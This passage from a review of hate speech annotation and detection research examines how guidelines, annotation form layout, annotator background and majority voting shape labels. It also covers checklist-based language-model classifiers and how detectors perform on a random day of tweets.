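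A majority vote hides minority views, so it makes sense only if the goal is a single standard. Discarding disputed posts works badly for both prescriptive teams, which lose the cases that would expose gaps in their rules, and descriptive teams, which lose the divided opinions they set out to record. Teams held meetings to discuss the labelling for twenty-four datasets, but reported using them to improve the guidelines for only ten.

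Wang and colleagues argue that each research team should choose a definition that suits its purpose and document its assumptions, rather than all agree on one, because every definition emphasises some aspects of hate and neglects others. Fortuna and colleagues would prefer new datasets to reuse existing categories. A platform enforcing its own policy has good reason to follow Wang's advice, but anyone who wants to combine datasets needs shared categories.

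*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a change that would help with both. Annotators would record each post's label and the guideline they applied, which datasets usually omit. If a team later dropped the rule about competition for council flats, it could find the affected posts without rereading the whole dataset.

### Question order and screen layout

The form annotators use can also change the labels, even when the definition stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets from Davidson's dataset. Everyone read the same tutorial and definitions, but each person was randomly assigned one of five forms. Three people labelled each tweet on each form. Unlike Davidson's original annotators, these annotators could mark a tweet as both hateful and offensive.

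| Form | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate question for all tweets, then offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive question for all tweets, then hate | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The form with the highest share of hate labels produced a quarter more of them than the single-screen form. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use a single screen, because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may tick the first answer that seems good enough. When people labelled all their tweets for one category and then all of them again for the other, they gave fewer positive answers in the second round, perhaps because they were tired.

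Question order mattered less than layout in this experiment. When the questions were on separate screens, asking about hate first raised the share of hateful labels by only 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but it could be chance, because it is only about twice the standard error in a simple comparison that treats every judgement as independent. They also summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) that found a larger order effect. Annotators in that experiment called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the hate question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

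Kern's team also compared the majority labels from the five forms and found a Krippendorff's alpha for hate speech between 0.48 and 0.60. Agreement could be this low even between two panels of three people using the same form. If one annotator's reliability were 0.29, a normal figure for this task, the expected agreement would be about 0.55. The experiment had only one panel per form for each tweet, so it cannot separate the effect of the form from ordinary disagreement. The overall shares of hate labels are better evidence of that effect, because they average over thousands of judgements.

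The choice of form had little effect on detectors. The team trained BERT on the labels from each form and tested each detector on labels from all five. AUC for hate speech ranged from 0.79 to 0.81, and a detector did no better on labels from its own form than on the others. The form therefore seems to affect how many posts count as hateful more than how a detector ranks them. The choice matters most to researchers who use the labels to estimate how common hate is.

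### Splitting the definition into questions

If hate speech definitions differ mainly in which elements they include, handling each element separately may help. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research, platforms, official bodies and chatbots into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions include the same four: a form of communication, a target, harmful content, and a link to characteristics that members of a group share. Only some include other elements, such as implicit hate, exceptions and likely consequences.

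They then built new definitions from these elements and gave them to three fairly small language models, along with posts from three datasets. Using the dataset's own definition produced a higher macro-averaged F1 than using none in only four of the nine model-dataset combinations. Without a definition, one of the models, Mistral-7B, misclassified 35% of HateCheck's harmless posts that resemble hateful ones. A definition that listed exceptions, such as attacks on a person's opinions, lowered that rate to 23% but raised the error rate on hateful posts with disguised spelling from 21% to 29%. With a definition that mentioned implicit hate, the two error rates were 28% and 20%, both lower than with no definition.

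*xList-Hate*, published in February 2026, goes further by never asking the language model whether a post is hate speech. The model answers ten yes-or-no questions instead:

1. Does the post target someone for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory about that characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise or demonise a group?
5. Does it blame a group for society's problems?
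6. Does it call for exclusion or unequal rights?
7. Does it threaten a group or wish it harm?
8. Does it call on others to commit violence?
9. Does the writer seem to mean it, and not to be quoting or joking?
10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked?

The model answers each question separately, with a short explanation and some examples, so that one answer cannot influence the next. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts posts by one answer at a time, then learns from a labelled dataset which combinations of answers count as hateful. The post about council flats might get a "yes" to questions 1 and 5 but a "no" to those about slurs and violence. A tree trained on HatEval could learn to flag that combination, while one trained on Davidson's dataset might learn not to.

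The team tested eight language models on five datasets, using trees trained on other datasets. The checklist had a higher AUC than a direct question in 37 of the 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.08. Splitting the definition is only one possible reason for the gain, because the checklist prompts also included explanations and examples, and the tree learned from labelled posts. The direct question had none of these.

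The checklist compares less favourably with fine-tuning, which trains a language model directly on labelled posts. The table shows AUC for Mistral-24B, which had some of the best checklist results, and how many of the eight models did better on other datasets with the checklist than with fine-tuning.

| Training dataset | Checklist, same dataset | Fine-tuned, same dataset | Checklist, other datasets | Fine-tuned, other datasets | Models for which the checklist did better on other datasets |
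|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 of 8 |
| HateXplain | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 5 of 8 |
| Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3 of 8 |

Fine-tuning transferred better than the checklist in 16 of 24 cases. The checklist's largest advantage, 0.90 against 0.66, may reflect a failed training run, since the fine-tuned model in that comparison scored 0.52 on HateCheck, barely above chance.

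The paper's claim that the checklist is more robust relies mainly on relative AUC, which is a detector's AUC on another dataset divided by its AUC on the dataset it was trained on. A low score on the training dataset therefore raises relative AUC. For the smallest model trained on Measuring Hate Speech, relative AUC averaged 108% with the checklist and 99% with fine-tuning, but the actual AUC on other datasets was 0.68 with the checklist and 0.85 with fine-tuning.

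The checklist's clearer benefit is that people can see why the detector reached a decision. For example, the dataset labels a violent song lyric containing slurs as hateful, but the detector classified it as not hateful because the answer to question 9 on the checklist was "no". A moderator who disagrees with the detector can see that this is the answer to dispute.

In the trees, dehumanisation, threats, slurs, the writer's sincerity and incitement also influenced the labels most, while the question about protected characteristics had little influence. The paper suggests that this question is redundant because dehumanising language and threats already imply a target. That may often be true, but people also threaten political opponents, and a tree that ignores the question could flag those threats as hate speech even where the definition excludes them. A platform that limits hate speech to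 attacks on protected groups might therefore need to make a protected target a requirement for the label.

Asking a model ten questions about each post is also slow. On one graphics processor, it took between 0.17 and 2.7 seconds per post, depending on the model, so the slowest model would need about a month for a million posts. If the ten questions cover everything a different definition requires, a team can reuse the stored answers to train a new tree for that definition with almost no extra computation.

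## How much annotator background explains, and what to do with disagreement, 2021–2026

Annotators who use the same guidelines still disagree, and earlier studies found that some of their differences are associated with politics, religion or identity. But a difference between group averages doesn't show how much of the disagreement group membership explains. Two groups' averages may differ by a fifth of a point on a five-point scale while people within each group differ by two or three points. A dataset needs a different mix of annotators if group membership explains most of the disagreement, but mainly needs more annotators per post if it explains little.

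### Dividing the variation

A multilevel model separates the sources of variation by giving each one its own term:

y(i,j) = m + a × g(j) + b × w(i) + c × g(j) × w(i) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i,j)

- y(i,j) is the rating that annotator j gives post i, and m is the baseline rating.
- g(j) is a trait of the annotator, such as 1 for women and 0 for men, and a is the average difference between the groups.
- w(i) is a feature of the wording, such as the number of slurs, and b is its effect on the rating.
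- c is the interaction, which is how much the effect of the wording differs between the groups.
- u(i) is anything else about the post that raises or lowers everyone's ratings.
- v(j) is the annotator's personal strictness, beyond what the trait predicts.
- e(i,j) is the remainder.

The remainder mixes an annotator's particular reaction to a post with inconsistency. Researchers can separate the two only by having the same person label the same post twice. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, cite a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Two people with identical views and the same inconsistency would also disagree with each other about 25% of the time. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, found that annotators in Kumar's dataset disagreed 35.9% of the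 time on whether a comment was toxic at all. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but much of the disagreement could be inconsistency.

### Many labels from one person

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, examine how leaving out v(j) changes estimates of group differences. They used POPQUORN, a dataset in which 262 Americans gave 13,036 offensiveness ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments, about 50 ratings per annotator. They first estimated the differences with a term for the post only, as the dataset's creators had done, and then added a term for the annotator. The table shows some of the differences between each group and its reference group (men, for non-binary annotators), in points on the five-point scale.

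| Group | Difference, post term only | Standard error | Difference, post and annotator terms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | −0.23 | 0.06 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Black | +0.18 | 0.04 | +0.19 | 0.16 |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.16 |
| Graduate degree | +0.07 | 0.03 | +0.07 | 0.09 |

Of the 16 group differences, 14 were significant in the first model and none were in the second. The differences hardly changed, but their standard errors became about 3.6 times as large. Without the annotator term, the model counts 50 ratings by one strict person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group, so a few unusually strict people can make the whole group look strict.

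A standard formula gives the size of this effect:

true variance of the estimate / apparent variance = 1 + (n − 1) × r

Here n is the number of ratings per annotator, and r is the share of the variation that comes from personal strictness after differences between posts are removed. A ratio of 3.6² with 50 ratings per annotator implies that r is about 0.24. The 13,036 ratings are therefore only about as informative for comparing groups as 1,000 ratings from 1,000 different people.

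A rough estimate from the same standard errors suggests that groups explain little of the disagreement. If the dataset has about as many women as men, the variance left after removing differences between posts is about 1.35. A gap of 0.2 points between two equally large groups contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.01, which is less than 1% of that variance. Annotators' personal strictness accounts for about 24%, and the remaining 75% or so comes from their reactions to particular posts and their inconsistency.

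The groups could still differ by half a point, because the second model's 95% interval for Black annotators runs from −0.13 to +0.50. Kumar's regression also lacked an annotator term, but with 17,280 participants, correcting for this would probably not remove an effect as large as that of religion.

### Traits combined with wording

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues looked for effects of traits, wording and their interactions in four datasets. They used a method that pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, and counted an effect only if its 90% interval excluded zero.

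| Dataset | Traits that survived on their own | Examples of surviving interactions |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | None | Hateful words raised ratings more among older annotators |
| Measuring Hate Speech | None | Age mattered more at the political extremes, in opposite directions |
| D3CODE, toxicity ratings from several countries | Concern for protecting vulnerable people | Women and slurs related to prostitution |
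| Kumar and colleagues, three samples with about 16% of the data | Whether the annotator would remove the comment, and whether it was fine to see | Having been a target of toxic comments and views on technology |

The interactions fit Sap and colleagues' earlier finding that the same people can be strict about some posts and lenient about others. But some interactions may be artifacts of the data. In Measuring Hate Speech, being Hindu interacted with non-standard spelling because Hindu annotators happened to receive more posts with such spelling and tended to rate them as not hateful. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators into two similar halves who had rated the same posts, only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both.

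The results for Kumar's dataset are weak evidence about demographics, because the model's inputs include whether the annotator wants the comment removed, which is close to calling it toxic. If religious annotators are stricter, they will both rate comments as more toxic and want more of them removed. Adding religion to a model that already includes the removal answer will then barely improve its predictions, even though religion is related to the ratings.

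### Polarized ratings

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, seem to contradict these results. They conclude that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarization, meaning that ratings of a post form separate peaks. They measure polarization by moving away from the most common rating, finding the largest rise in the share of people between neighbouring ratings, and dividing it by the share who chose the most common rating. If three people rate a post 1 and two rate it 5, the score is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. If two rate it 1, two rate it 2 and one rates it 3, there is no second peak and the score is 0.

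They then compare the polarization within a group, P(group), with the average in randomly formed groups of the same size, P(random):

attribution score = (P(group) − P(random)) / (1 − P(random))

This differs from Maurer's main effects, which measure whether a group is stricter on average. If men rate one post 5 and another 1, and women do the reverse, the two groups have the same average, but gender explains all the polarization. In a multilevel model, this would appear as an interaction between gender and the content of the posts, so both studies could be right.

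The table shows the attribution scores for African American annotators, men and women. Asterisks mark the scores reported as significant. The two DICES datasets contain conversations with chatbots, which people rated for bias.

| Dataset | African American annotators | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | +0.21* | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Sap and colleagues | No score | +0.09* | −0.24* |
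| DICES-350 | −0.04* | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| DICES-990 | +0.09* | +0.03* | −0.02* |

Gender is significant in only two datasets, and the score for African American annotators changes sign. The meaning of the sign is also unclear. By the printed formula, a positive score means that a group's members disagree with each other more than a random group would. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos instead interpret it as the group disagreeing with everyone else.

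Their significance test also appears to have the repeated-labels problem. They form the random groups separately for each post, so an unusual person's ratings don't stay together as they do in a real group. This matters in DICES-350, where the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations. The only dataset in both studies is Kumar's, where gender is not significant in the polarization analysis and did not hold up in all three of Maurer's samples. The studies therefore don't conflict directly, and the evidence that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarization is weak.

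### Whether background helps predict labels

A real difference between groups may do little to help predict what one person will say. Suppose 20% of non-religious annotators and 32% of very religious ones would call a comment toxic. Most people in both groups would not, so the best guess for anyone in either group is "not toxic". Assuming that individuals resemble their group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

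In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether background helps predict the labels given by 5,002 of Kumar's annotators. Their baseline model learned from each person's own labels. They then added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and as a control they shuffled people between groups. For men, macro-averaged F1 was 0.680 with the baseline, 0.677 with real groups and 0.676 with shuffled groups. For women, the scores were 0.622, 0.623 and 0.624. The differences between models were not significant for any trait. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Biester and colleagues, which found no significant differences between men's and women's annotations in four language tasks.

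However, the baseline already had an average of about 17 labels from each person, which may reveal more about them than gender or age does. Demographic data could still help with people for whom a model has no labels. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with five datasets, including POPQUORN. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

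For new texts rated by annotators already in the training data, the four traits improved predictions, but each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number brought no further gain. For new annotators, neither helped noticeably. The traits had helped mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the model had apparently learned to recognise these individuals from their traits. Differences between countries might be more useful for prediction, but all the annotators lived in the United States.

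The same objection applies to two studies with more positive results. Using Kumar's data, Gordon and colleagues predicted individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.90 for a standard classifier, 0.81 for a model given annotators' traits, and 0.61 for one also given their identities. The test used new comments, rated by annotators who also appeared in the training data.

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that earlier work failed because it considered too few traits at once. They combined eight or more, including income and political ideology, and tested on Measuring Hate Speech and Kumar's toxicity dataset. They split the data by text, so nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test set, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test set, had appeared in training. A model could probably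 identify most of these annotators by their combination of traits. The table shows F1 for the harmful class with three language models used to encode the text.

| Language model | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with traits | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

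The gains in the first row are large mostly because the text-only model is poor. Flagging every post would score about 0.60 on the hate speech data and 0.62 on the toxicity data. With BERT and RoBERTa, annotator traits add about 0.01 for hate speech and 0.03 for toxicity. Demographic information can still show who is missing from a pool of annotators, but it is a poor substitute for asking those people how they would label the posts.

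### Majority vote and its alternatives

If most disagreement is individual, majority vote has an advantage because random errors tend to cancel out. Critics object that it also removes consistent minority views. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls it a "primary site of demographic discrimination". A group that makes up 13% of the annotators would hold a majority on a randomly chosen panel of three only about 5% of the time, so it would nearly always lose a vote against everyone else. But this assumes that the group's members share a view, and earlier studies found that members of the same group often disagree.

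Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, take the majority vote after prediction instead of before training. They trained BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 posts from the platform Gab, labelled by 18 annotators, about three per post. The model has a separate final layer for each annotator, trained to predict that person's labels, and the rest of the model is shared. For a new post, it predicts 18 labels and takes the majority.

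This method had an F1 of 0.595 against the majority human label, compared with 0.573 for ordinary training on majority labels. Precision rose from 0.50 to 0.59, while recall fell from 0.69 to 0.60. Much of the change therefore comes from flagging fewer posts, and a different cutoff might have produced a similar gain. The method also needs many labels per person. The Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 each, compared with roughly 20 to 30 in Kumar's dataset.

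The spread of the 18 predictions may be more useful. Davani and colleagues measure it as p × (1 − p), where p is the share of predicted labels that are hateful. It is 0 when all the predictions agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.049 when the model matched the human majority and 0.170 when it did not, so a platform could send posts with a wide spread to human moderators. Separate layers may not be necessary for this, because a simpler model they trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well.

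Jury learning, developed by Gordon and colleagues, lets the user decide whose predicted labels count. A moderator might ask for a jury of 12 with six women and four Black members. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the comment, and combines the results. The jury's makeup can also change with the subject, for example to include more women for comments about a women's rights campaign.

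Gordon's team asked 18 moderators from platforms such as Reddit and Discord to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white people in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. This doesn't show that the juries' decisions were better, and some of the differences may come from the prediction method instead of the jury's composition. A fairer comparison would use the same method with a jury that matched the original dataset.

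Another approach is to train a model on the distribution of labels. If two annotators choose "hateful" and one chooses "offensive", the model learns from the shares 0.67 and 0.33 instead of a single label. One common way is to minimise cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ p(k) × log q(k)

Here p(k) is the share of annotators who chose label k, and q(k) is the probability the model assigns to it. The loss is smallest when the two match, so training penalises a model for being certain about a post that divided annotators. With only three annotators, however, the shares are a crude estimate of how a larger group would label the post.

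### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three of these approaches on HateXplain, where three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which proposes grouping annotators by how often they agree, reports an agreement coefficient of 0.46 for the dataset. Of the 15,383 training posts, 48.7% had at least one dissenting label, which a majority vote hides.

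Most disputes in the test set were about whether a post was harmful at all. On 57.4% of the disputed posts, at least one annotator chose normal and at least one chose hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues present the line between hateful and offensive as the main source of disagreement, but annotators split only between those two labels on the other 42.6%. That is still more than the third or so expected if disputes were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels.

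The annotators had also highlighted the words that led to their choice. For 58.2% of pairs who disagreed on whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. This suggests that people often noticed the same words but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. It does not rule out carelessness, because a hurried annotator would also highlight an obvious slur.

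The team then trained BERT on majority labels, on label distributions, and with a separate final layer for each of 106 annotators, averaging the predictions from those layers.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Confidence in errors on the hateful–offensive line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Label distributions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
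| One prediction per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training cannot make up for the information that majority vote discards, but their test cannot establish this because it appears to count the majority label as correct even on disputed posts. A model that correctly predicted the dissenting view would lose accuracy. When a post splits annotators two to one, a randomly chosen member of the panel matches the majority only two thirds of the time, so 58% accuracy is not far below a human result. A test of whether a model preserves disagreement should compare the share of annotators it predicts for each label with the shares in a larger panel.

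The lower confidence in the last two rows could help moderators find uncertain posts. But averaging 106 sets of predictions tends to lower confidence on all posts, and the comparison covers only errors, so it doesn't show that the model is less confident on disputed posts than on clear ones.

### The moderator still has to decide

The best argument for keeping individual labels is that a team can compute a majority label from them later, but cannot recover them from the majority label. Researchers can also use them to check whether a group was regularly outvoted, whether one annotator was unusually strict, or how results change under another voting rule. Every alternative to majority vote described here requires them.

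A moderator, however, must either remove a post or leave it up. If a model predicts that 40% of readers would call the post hateful, someone still has to choose the cutoff for removal. Majority vote sets it at 50%. A platform might choose 30% to protect people under attack, or 70% to protect speech, and no model can determine which is right. Gordon and colleagues, writing about juries, similarly argue that no classifier can satisfy people who disagree about the same comment.

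When a platform enforces prescriptive guidelines, using more annotators or more diverse ones does not guarantee that their vote will match the policy. The platform can still use individual labels to choose posts for a second review.

Xu and Jurgens point out that keeping and modelling disagreement requires more labels and computing power, and that collecting demographic data creates privacy risks. They also warn that models with little data on a small group may reproduce stereotypes about it. To learn how such a group sees a disputed kind of post, a platform would do better to pay more people from that group to label examples than to infer their answers from a few demographic traits.

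## Measuring coverage against a full day of Twitter, 2024–2026

A detector can learn only from the posts in its dataset, however carefully annotators label them. Two surveys from 2024 examined what those posts cover. *From Languages to Geographies*, by Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, counted datasets by language and traced where the people who wrote the posts lived. *The Unseen Targets of Hate*, by Yu and colleagues, recorded which target groups datasets focus on.

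For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues labelled a random sample of one day's tweets. This let them study hate on the platform without searching for it, which neither survey could do. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) later enlarged the sample and used a narrower definition of hate.

### Languages and countries

The language survey began with 143 datasets in eight widely spoken languages and kept the 75 that had documentation, dealt with hate speech and were still obtainable. Of these, 29 (39%) were in English, 12 in Arabic, seven each in Spanish and German, six each in French and Turkish, five in Portuguese and three in Indonesian. The imbalance has shrunk since 2016, when English was the only one of the eight languages with any datasets. Some of the imbalance comes from lost data, as the team could not obtain half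 of the Indonesian datasets they found or 38% of the Portuguese ones.

Counting by language hides differences between countries. A common short form of "Pakistani", for instance, is neutral in Pakistan but a racial slur in Britain. Tonneau and colleagues used location tags and profile information to work out where people whose tweets appear in English, Arabic and Spanish datasets lived. Most of those tweeting in English lived in the United States or Britain, most in Arabic in Jordan, and most in Spanish in Chile or Spain. Relative to their numbers of speakers, the countries underrepresented were India, Nigeria and Pakistan for English; Egypt, Algeria and Iraq for Arabic; and Colombia, Venezuela and Peru for Spanish.

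The causes of the skew differ by language. For English, the countries' shares closely follow those among Twitter users in general (a correlation of 0.99), so much of the skew comes from the platform. For Arabic the correlation is only 0.21, mainly because the team behind the largest dataset chose users in Jordan. Chile is prominent in the Spanish datasets because one team searched for Chilean slang. The English result is based on limited evidence, because the researchers could determine the user's location for only 50,116 tweets, about 8% of all the posts in the English datasets.

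None of the English datasets with real posts gives both where its posts and where its annotators came from. About two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets give both, and in those the two at least partly match. Without this information, nobody can check whether annotators knew the slang they were judging.

### A random sample of one day

*HateDay* uses tweets from an earlier project that collected every public tweet from a 24-hour period in September 2022, about 375 million tweets by 40 million users. After removing retweets, Tonneau and colleagues drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of the eight languages. They also drew 20,000 each from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, where people tweet mostly in English, for a total of 240,000 tweets in 12 samples.

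Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under detailed prescriptive guidelines, and a majority vote decided the label. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless, so this figure is a poor measure of agreement on hate.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

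The team then tested detectors on *HateDay*, using up to five of the most downloaded public ones for each language or country, along with Perspective's score for attacks on identity and two small language models. They ran the same detectors on HateCheck and on "academic datasets", a 10% sample of all the existing datasets they could combine for each language or country. Average precision was 0.872 on HateCheck, 0.40 on the academic datasets and 0.094 on *HateDay*.

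Those figures are averages over every detector, including weak ones. The best detector for each sample had an average precision of about 0.20 on *HateDay*. The best scores averaged 0.23 in the five European languages and 0.09 in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. No cutoff gave the best detector both precision and recall above 50% in any sample. The highest F1 was 0.47, for India.

The two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, performed poorly partly because of how they were tested. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and scored the tweet by the share of "hateful" answers, so only four scores were possible. Tweets with the same score cannot be ranked against each other, which lowers average precision when only a tiny share of the tweets with the top score are hateful.

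### How much of the gap comes from rarity

Average precision depends on the share of posts that are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 0.69 on HateCheck and 0.007 on *HateDay*. The drop in raw scores therefore exaggerates how much worse the detectors are at telling hateful posts from non-hateful ones on *HateDay*.

The *HateDay* paper does not report what share of posts in the academic datasets are hateful. The lowest detector scores set a rough upper limit on that share, because a detector should seldom do much worse than a random ranking. By that reasoning, at most about 10% of the academic posts in Arabic and 22% of those in English are hateful.

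A simple model can estimate how the rarity of hateful posts affects average precision. Suppose a detector's scores for hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for hateful posts further to the right. The distance between the curves and the share of hateful posts then determine average precision. Each row of the table uses the distance that reproduces the reported average precision, then lowers the share of hateful posts to 0.7% without changing that distance.

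| Test set | Reported average precision | Assumed share hateful | Expected average precision with 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.87 | 69% | 0.03 |
| Academic datasets | 0.40 | 30% | 0.01 |
| Academic datasets | 0.40 | 20% | 0.02 |
| Academic datasets | 0.40 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Academic datasets | 0.40 | 5% | 0.12 |

The actual score on *HateDay*, 0.094, is higher than the expected score in every row except the last. So the rarity of hate among random tweets could by itself explain the whole gap, unless fewer than about 7% of the academic posts are hateful. The random tweets may even have been easier to rank than the academic posts, since everyday remarks are easier to tell from hate than the harmless posts in keyword samples are.

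Individual detectors show the same pattern. Perspective's average precision on French was 0.40 on the academic datasets and 0.38 on *HateDay*, even though hate was far rarer in *HateDay*'s random tweets. On English it fell from 0.53 or 0.59 (the paper gives both figures) to 0.10. If 20% of the English academic posts were hateful, the model would predict a fall to about 0.03 or 0.04.

The estimate depends on the bell curves. If some hateful posts are so plainly abusive that a detector always ranks them first, average precision would fall less as hate became rarer, and harder posts could account for part of the gap. The academic scores may also be higher because the academic collections combine nearly all public datasets, and the public detectors were trained on some of them. The Indonesian detector scored 0.90 on academic data and 0.035 on *HateDay*, which would be less surprising if it had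 been trained on many of the academic posts.

Most flags are wrong whatever the cause, so the cause makes little difference to someone who wants to remove posts automatically. It does affect the choice of remedy, because training on more difficult posts may do little to reduce errors that come from the large number of ordinary ones.

### Which detectors do best on ordinary tweets

The rarity of hate speech does not distort comparisons between detectors tested on the same tweets. The table shows average precision for the six detectors that Tonneau and colleagues evaluated on English, with 95% confidence intervals for *HateDay*.

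| Detector | HateCheck | Academic datasets | *HateDay*, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa from the four-round study by Vidgen and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.04 (0.02–0.06) |
| Perspective | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.10 (0.07–0.14) |
| BERTweet from the pysentimiento toolkit | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.09 (0.05–0.13) |
| DeHateBERT | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.07 (0.03–0.12) |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
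| IMSyPP | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.01 (under 0.01) |

The RoBERTa detector, which was trained on posts that annotators wrote to fool it, ranked first on HateCheck and on the academic datasets but fourth on the random tweets. BERTweet ranked fifth on the academic datasets and second on the random tweets. The intervals for the top four detectors mostly overlap, so their exact order on *HateDay* is uncertain. However, these results don't suggest that training on deliberately difficult posts made a detector better on ordinary ones.

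Perspective had the highest average precision in seven of the eight languages. This may be because its developers aimed to make it work on unfamiliar data. Google updates it periodically, so the same test could give different results at another time.

Offensive tweets caused many of the errors. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that each sample's best detector scored highest were offensive but not hateful. In five of the 12 samples (Arabic, English, Portuguese, Kenya and the United States), offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Davidson's team had already found that detectors confuse offensive language with hate speech. The problem is worse on a platform because there is much more offensive material to confuse with hate.

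Neutral tweets with high scores often quoted or reported hate, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were one or two letters away from a hateful statement. A tweet calling emigration a catastrophe, for example, could be hateful if it said "immigration" instead. Some were replies that might have been hateful, but annotators could not tell without the rest of the conversation.

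The researchers counted hateful tweets as missed if they fell outside the top 1% of scores. Annotators were more likely to have disagreed about these than about other hateful tweets. Attacks on political groups made up a larger share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in 10 of the 12 samples, as did attacks on gender in seven. Religious hate made up a smaller share of the missed tweets in 10 samples, and racial hate in eight.

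### Studied targets and actual targets

The two groups over-represented among the misses were also the ones that datasets tend to neglect. Tonneau and colleagues took each target's share of the datasets in each language from the review by Yu and colleagues, and they classified the four countries' datasets themselves. In eight of the 12 samples, political hate made up a much larger share of the hate in *HateDay* than of the datasets. Gender-based hate was often more common in the tweets than in the datasets, and religious hate was less common.

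The Indian datasets came closer to matching the hate on Twitter. Four of the five cover religion, and religious hate, mostly against Muslims, made up 41% of the hate in the Indian tweets. The best detector had an average precision of 0.43 on the Indian sample, the highest of the 12 samples.

To measure the match, the team used cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ a(k) × b(k) / (√Σ a(k)² × √Σ b(k)²)

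Here a(k) is the share of datasets that focus on target k, and b(k) is the share of hateful tweets aimed at that target. The similarity is 1 if the shares are the same and 0 if the datasets cover only targets that receive no hateful tweets. Suppose 80% of datasets concern religion and 20% politics, while 20% of hateful tweets concern religion and 80% politics. The similarity would be (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.68, or about 0.47.

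Across the 12 samples, this similarity correlated with detection performance (0.76). The amount of labelled data had no statistically significant correlation with performance (−0.47). French had about 18,000 labelled posts and a best score of 0.38, while English had about 590,000 and a best score of 0.10. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that covering the right targets may matter more than collecting more data.

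With 12 points, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.93. The points are also not independent, since the English and American samples share detectors and academic data. A more serious problem is that average precision depends on how common hate is, which varies between the samples. In the larger samples of the 2026 audit, the correlation between the share of hate and the best average precision is 0.50. Without Turkish, which Perspective did not support, it rises to 0.77. Differences in how common hate is could therefore produce much of the pattern that the *HateDay* paper attributes to targets. A better test would train the same detector on datasets in one language with different mixes of targets, then compare the results on the same random tweets.

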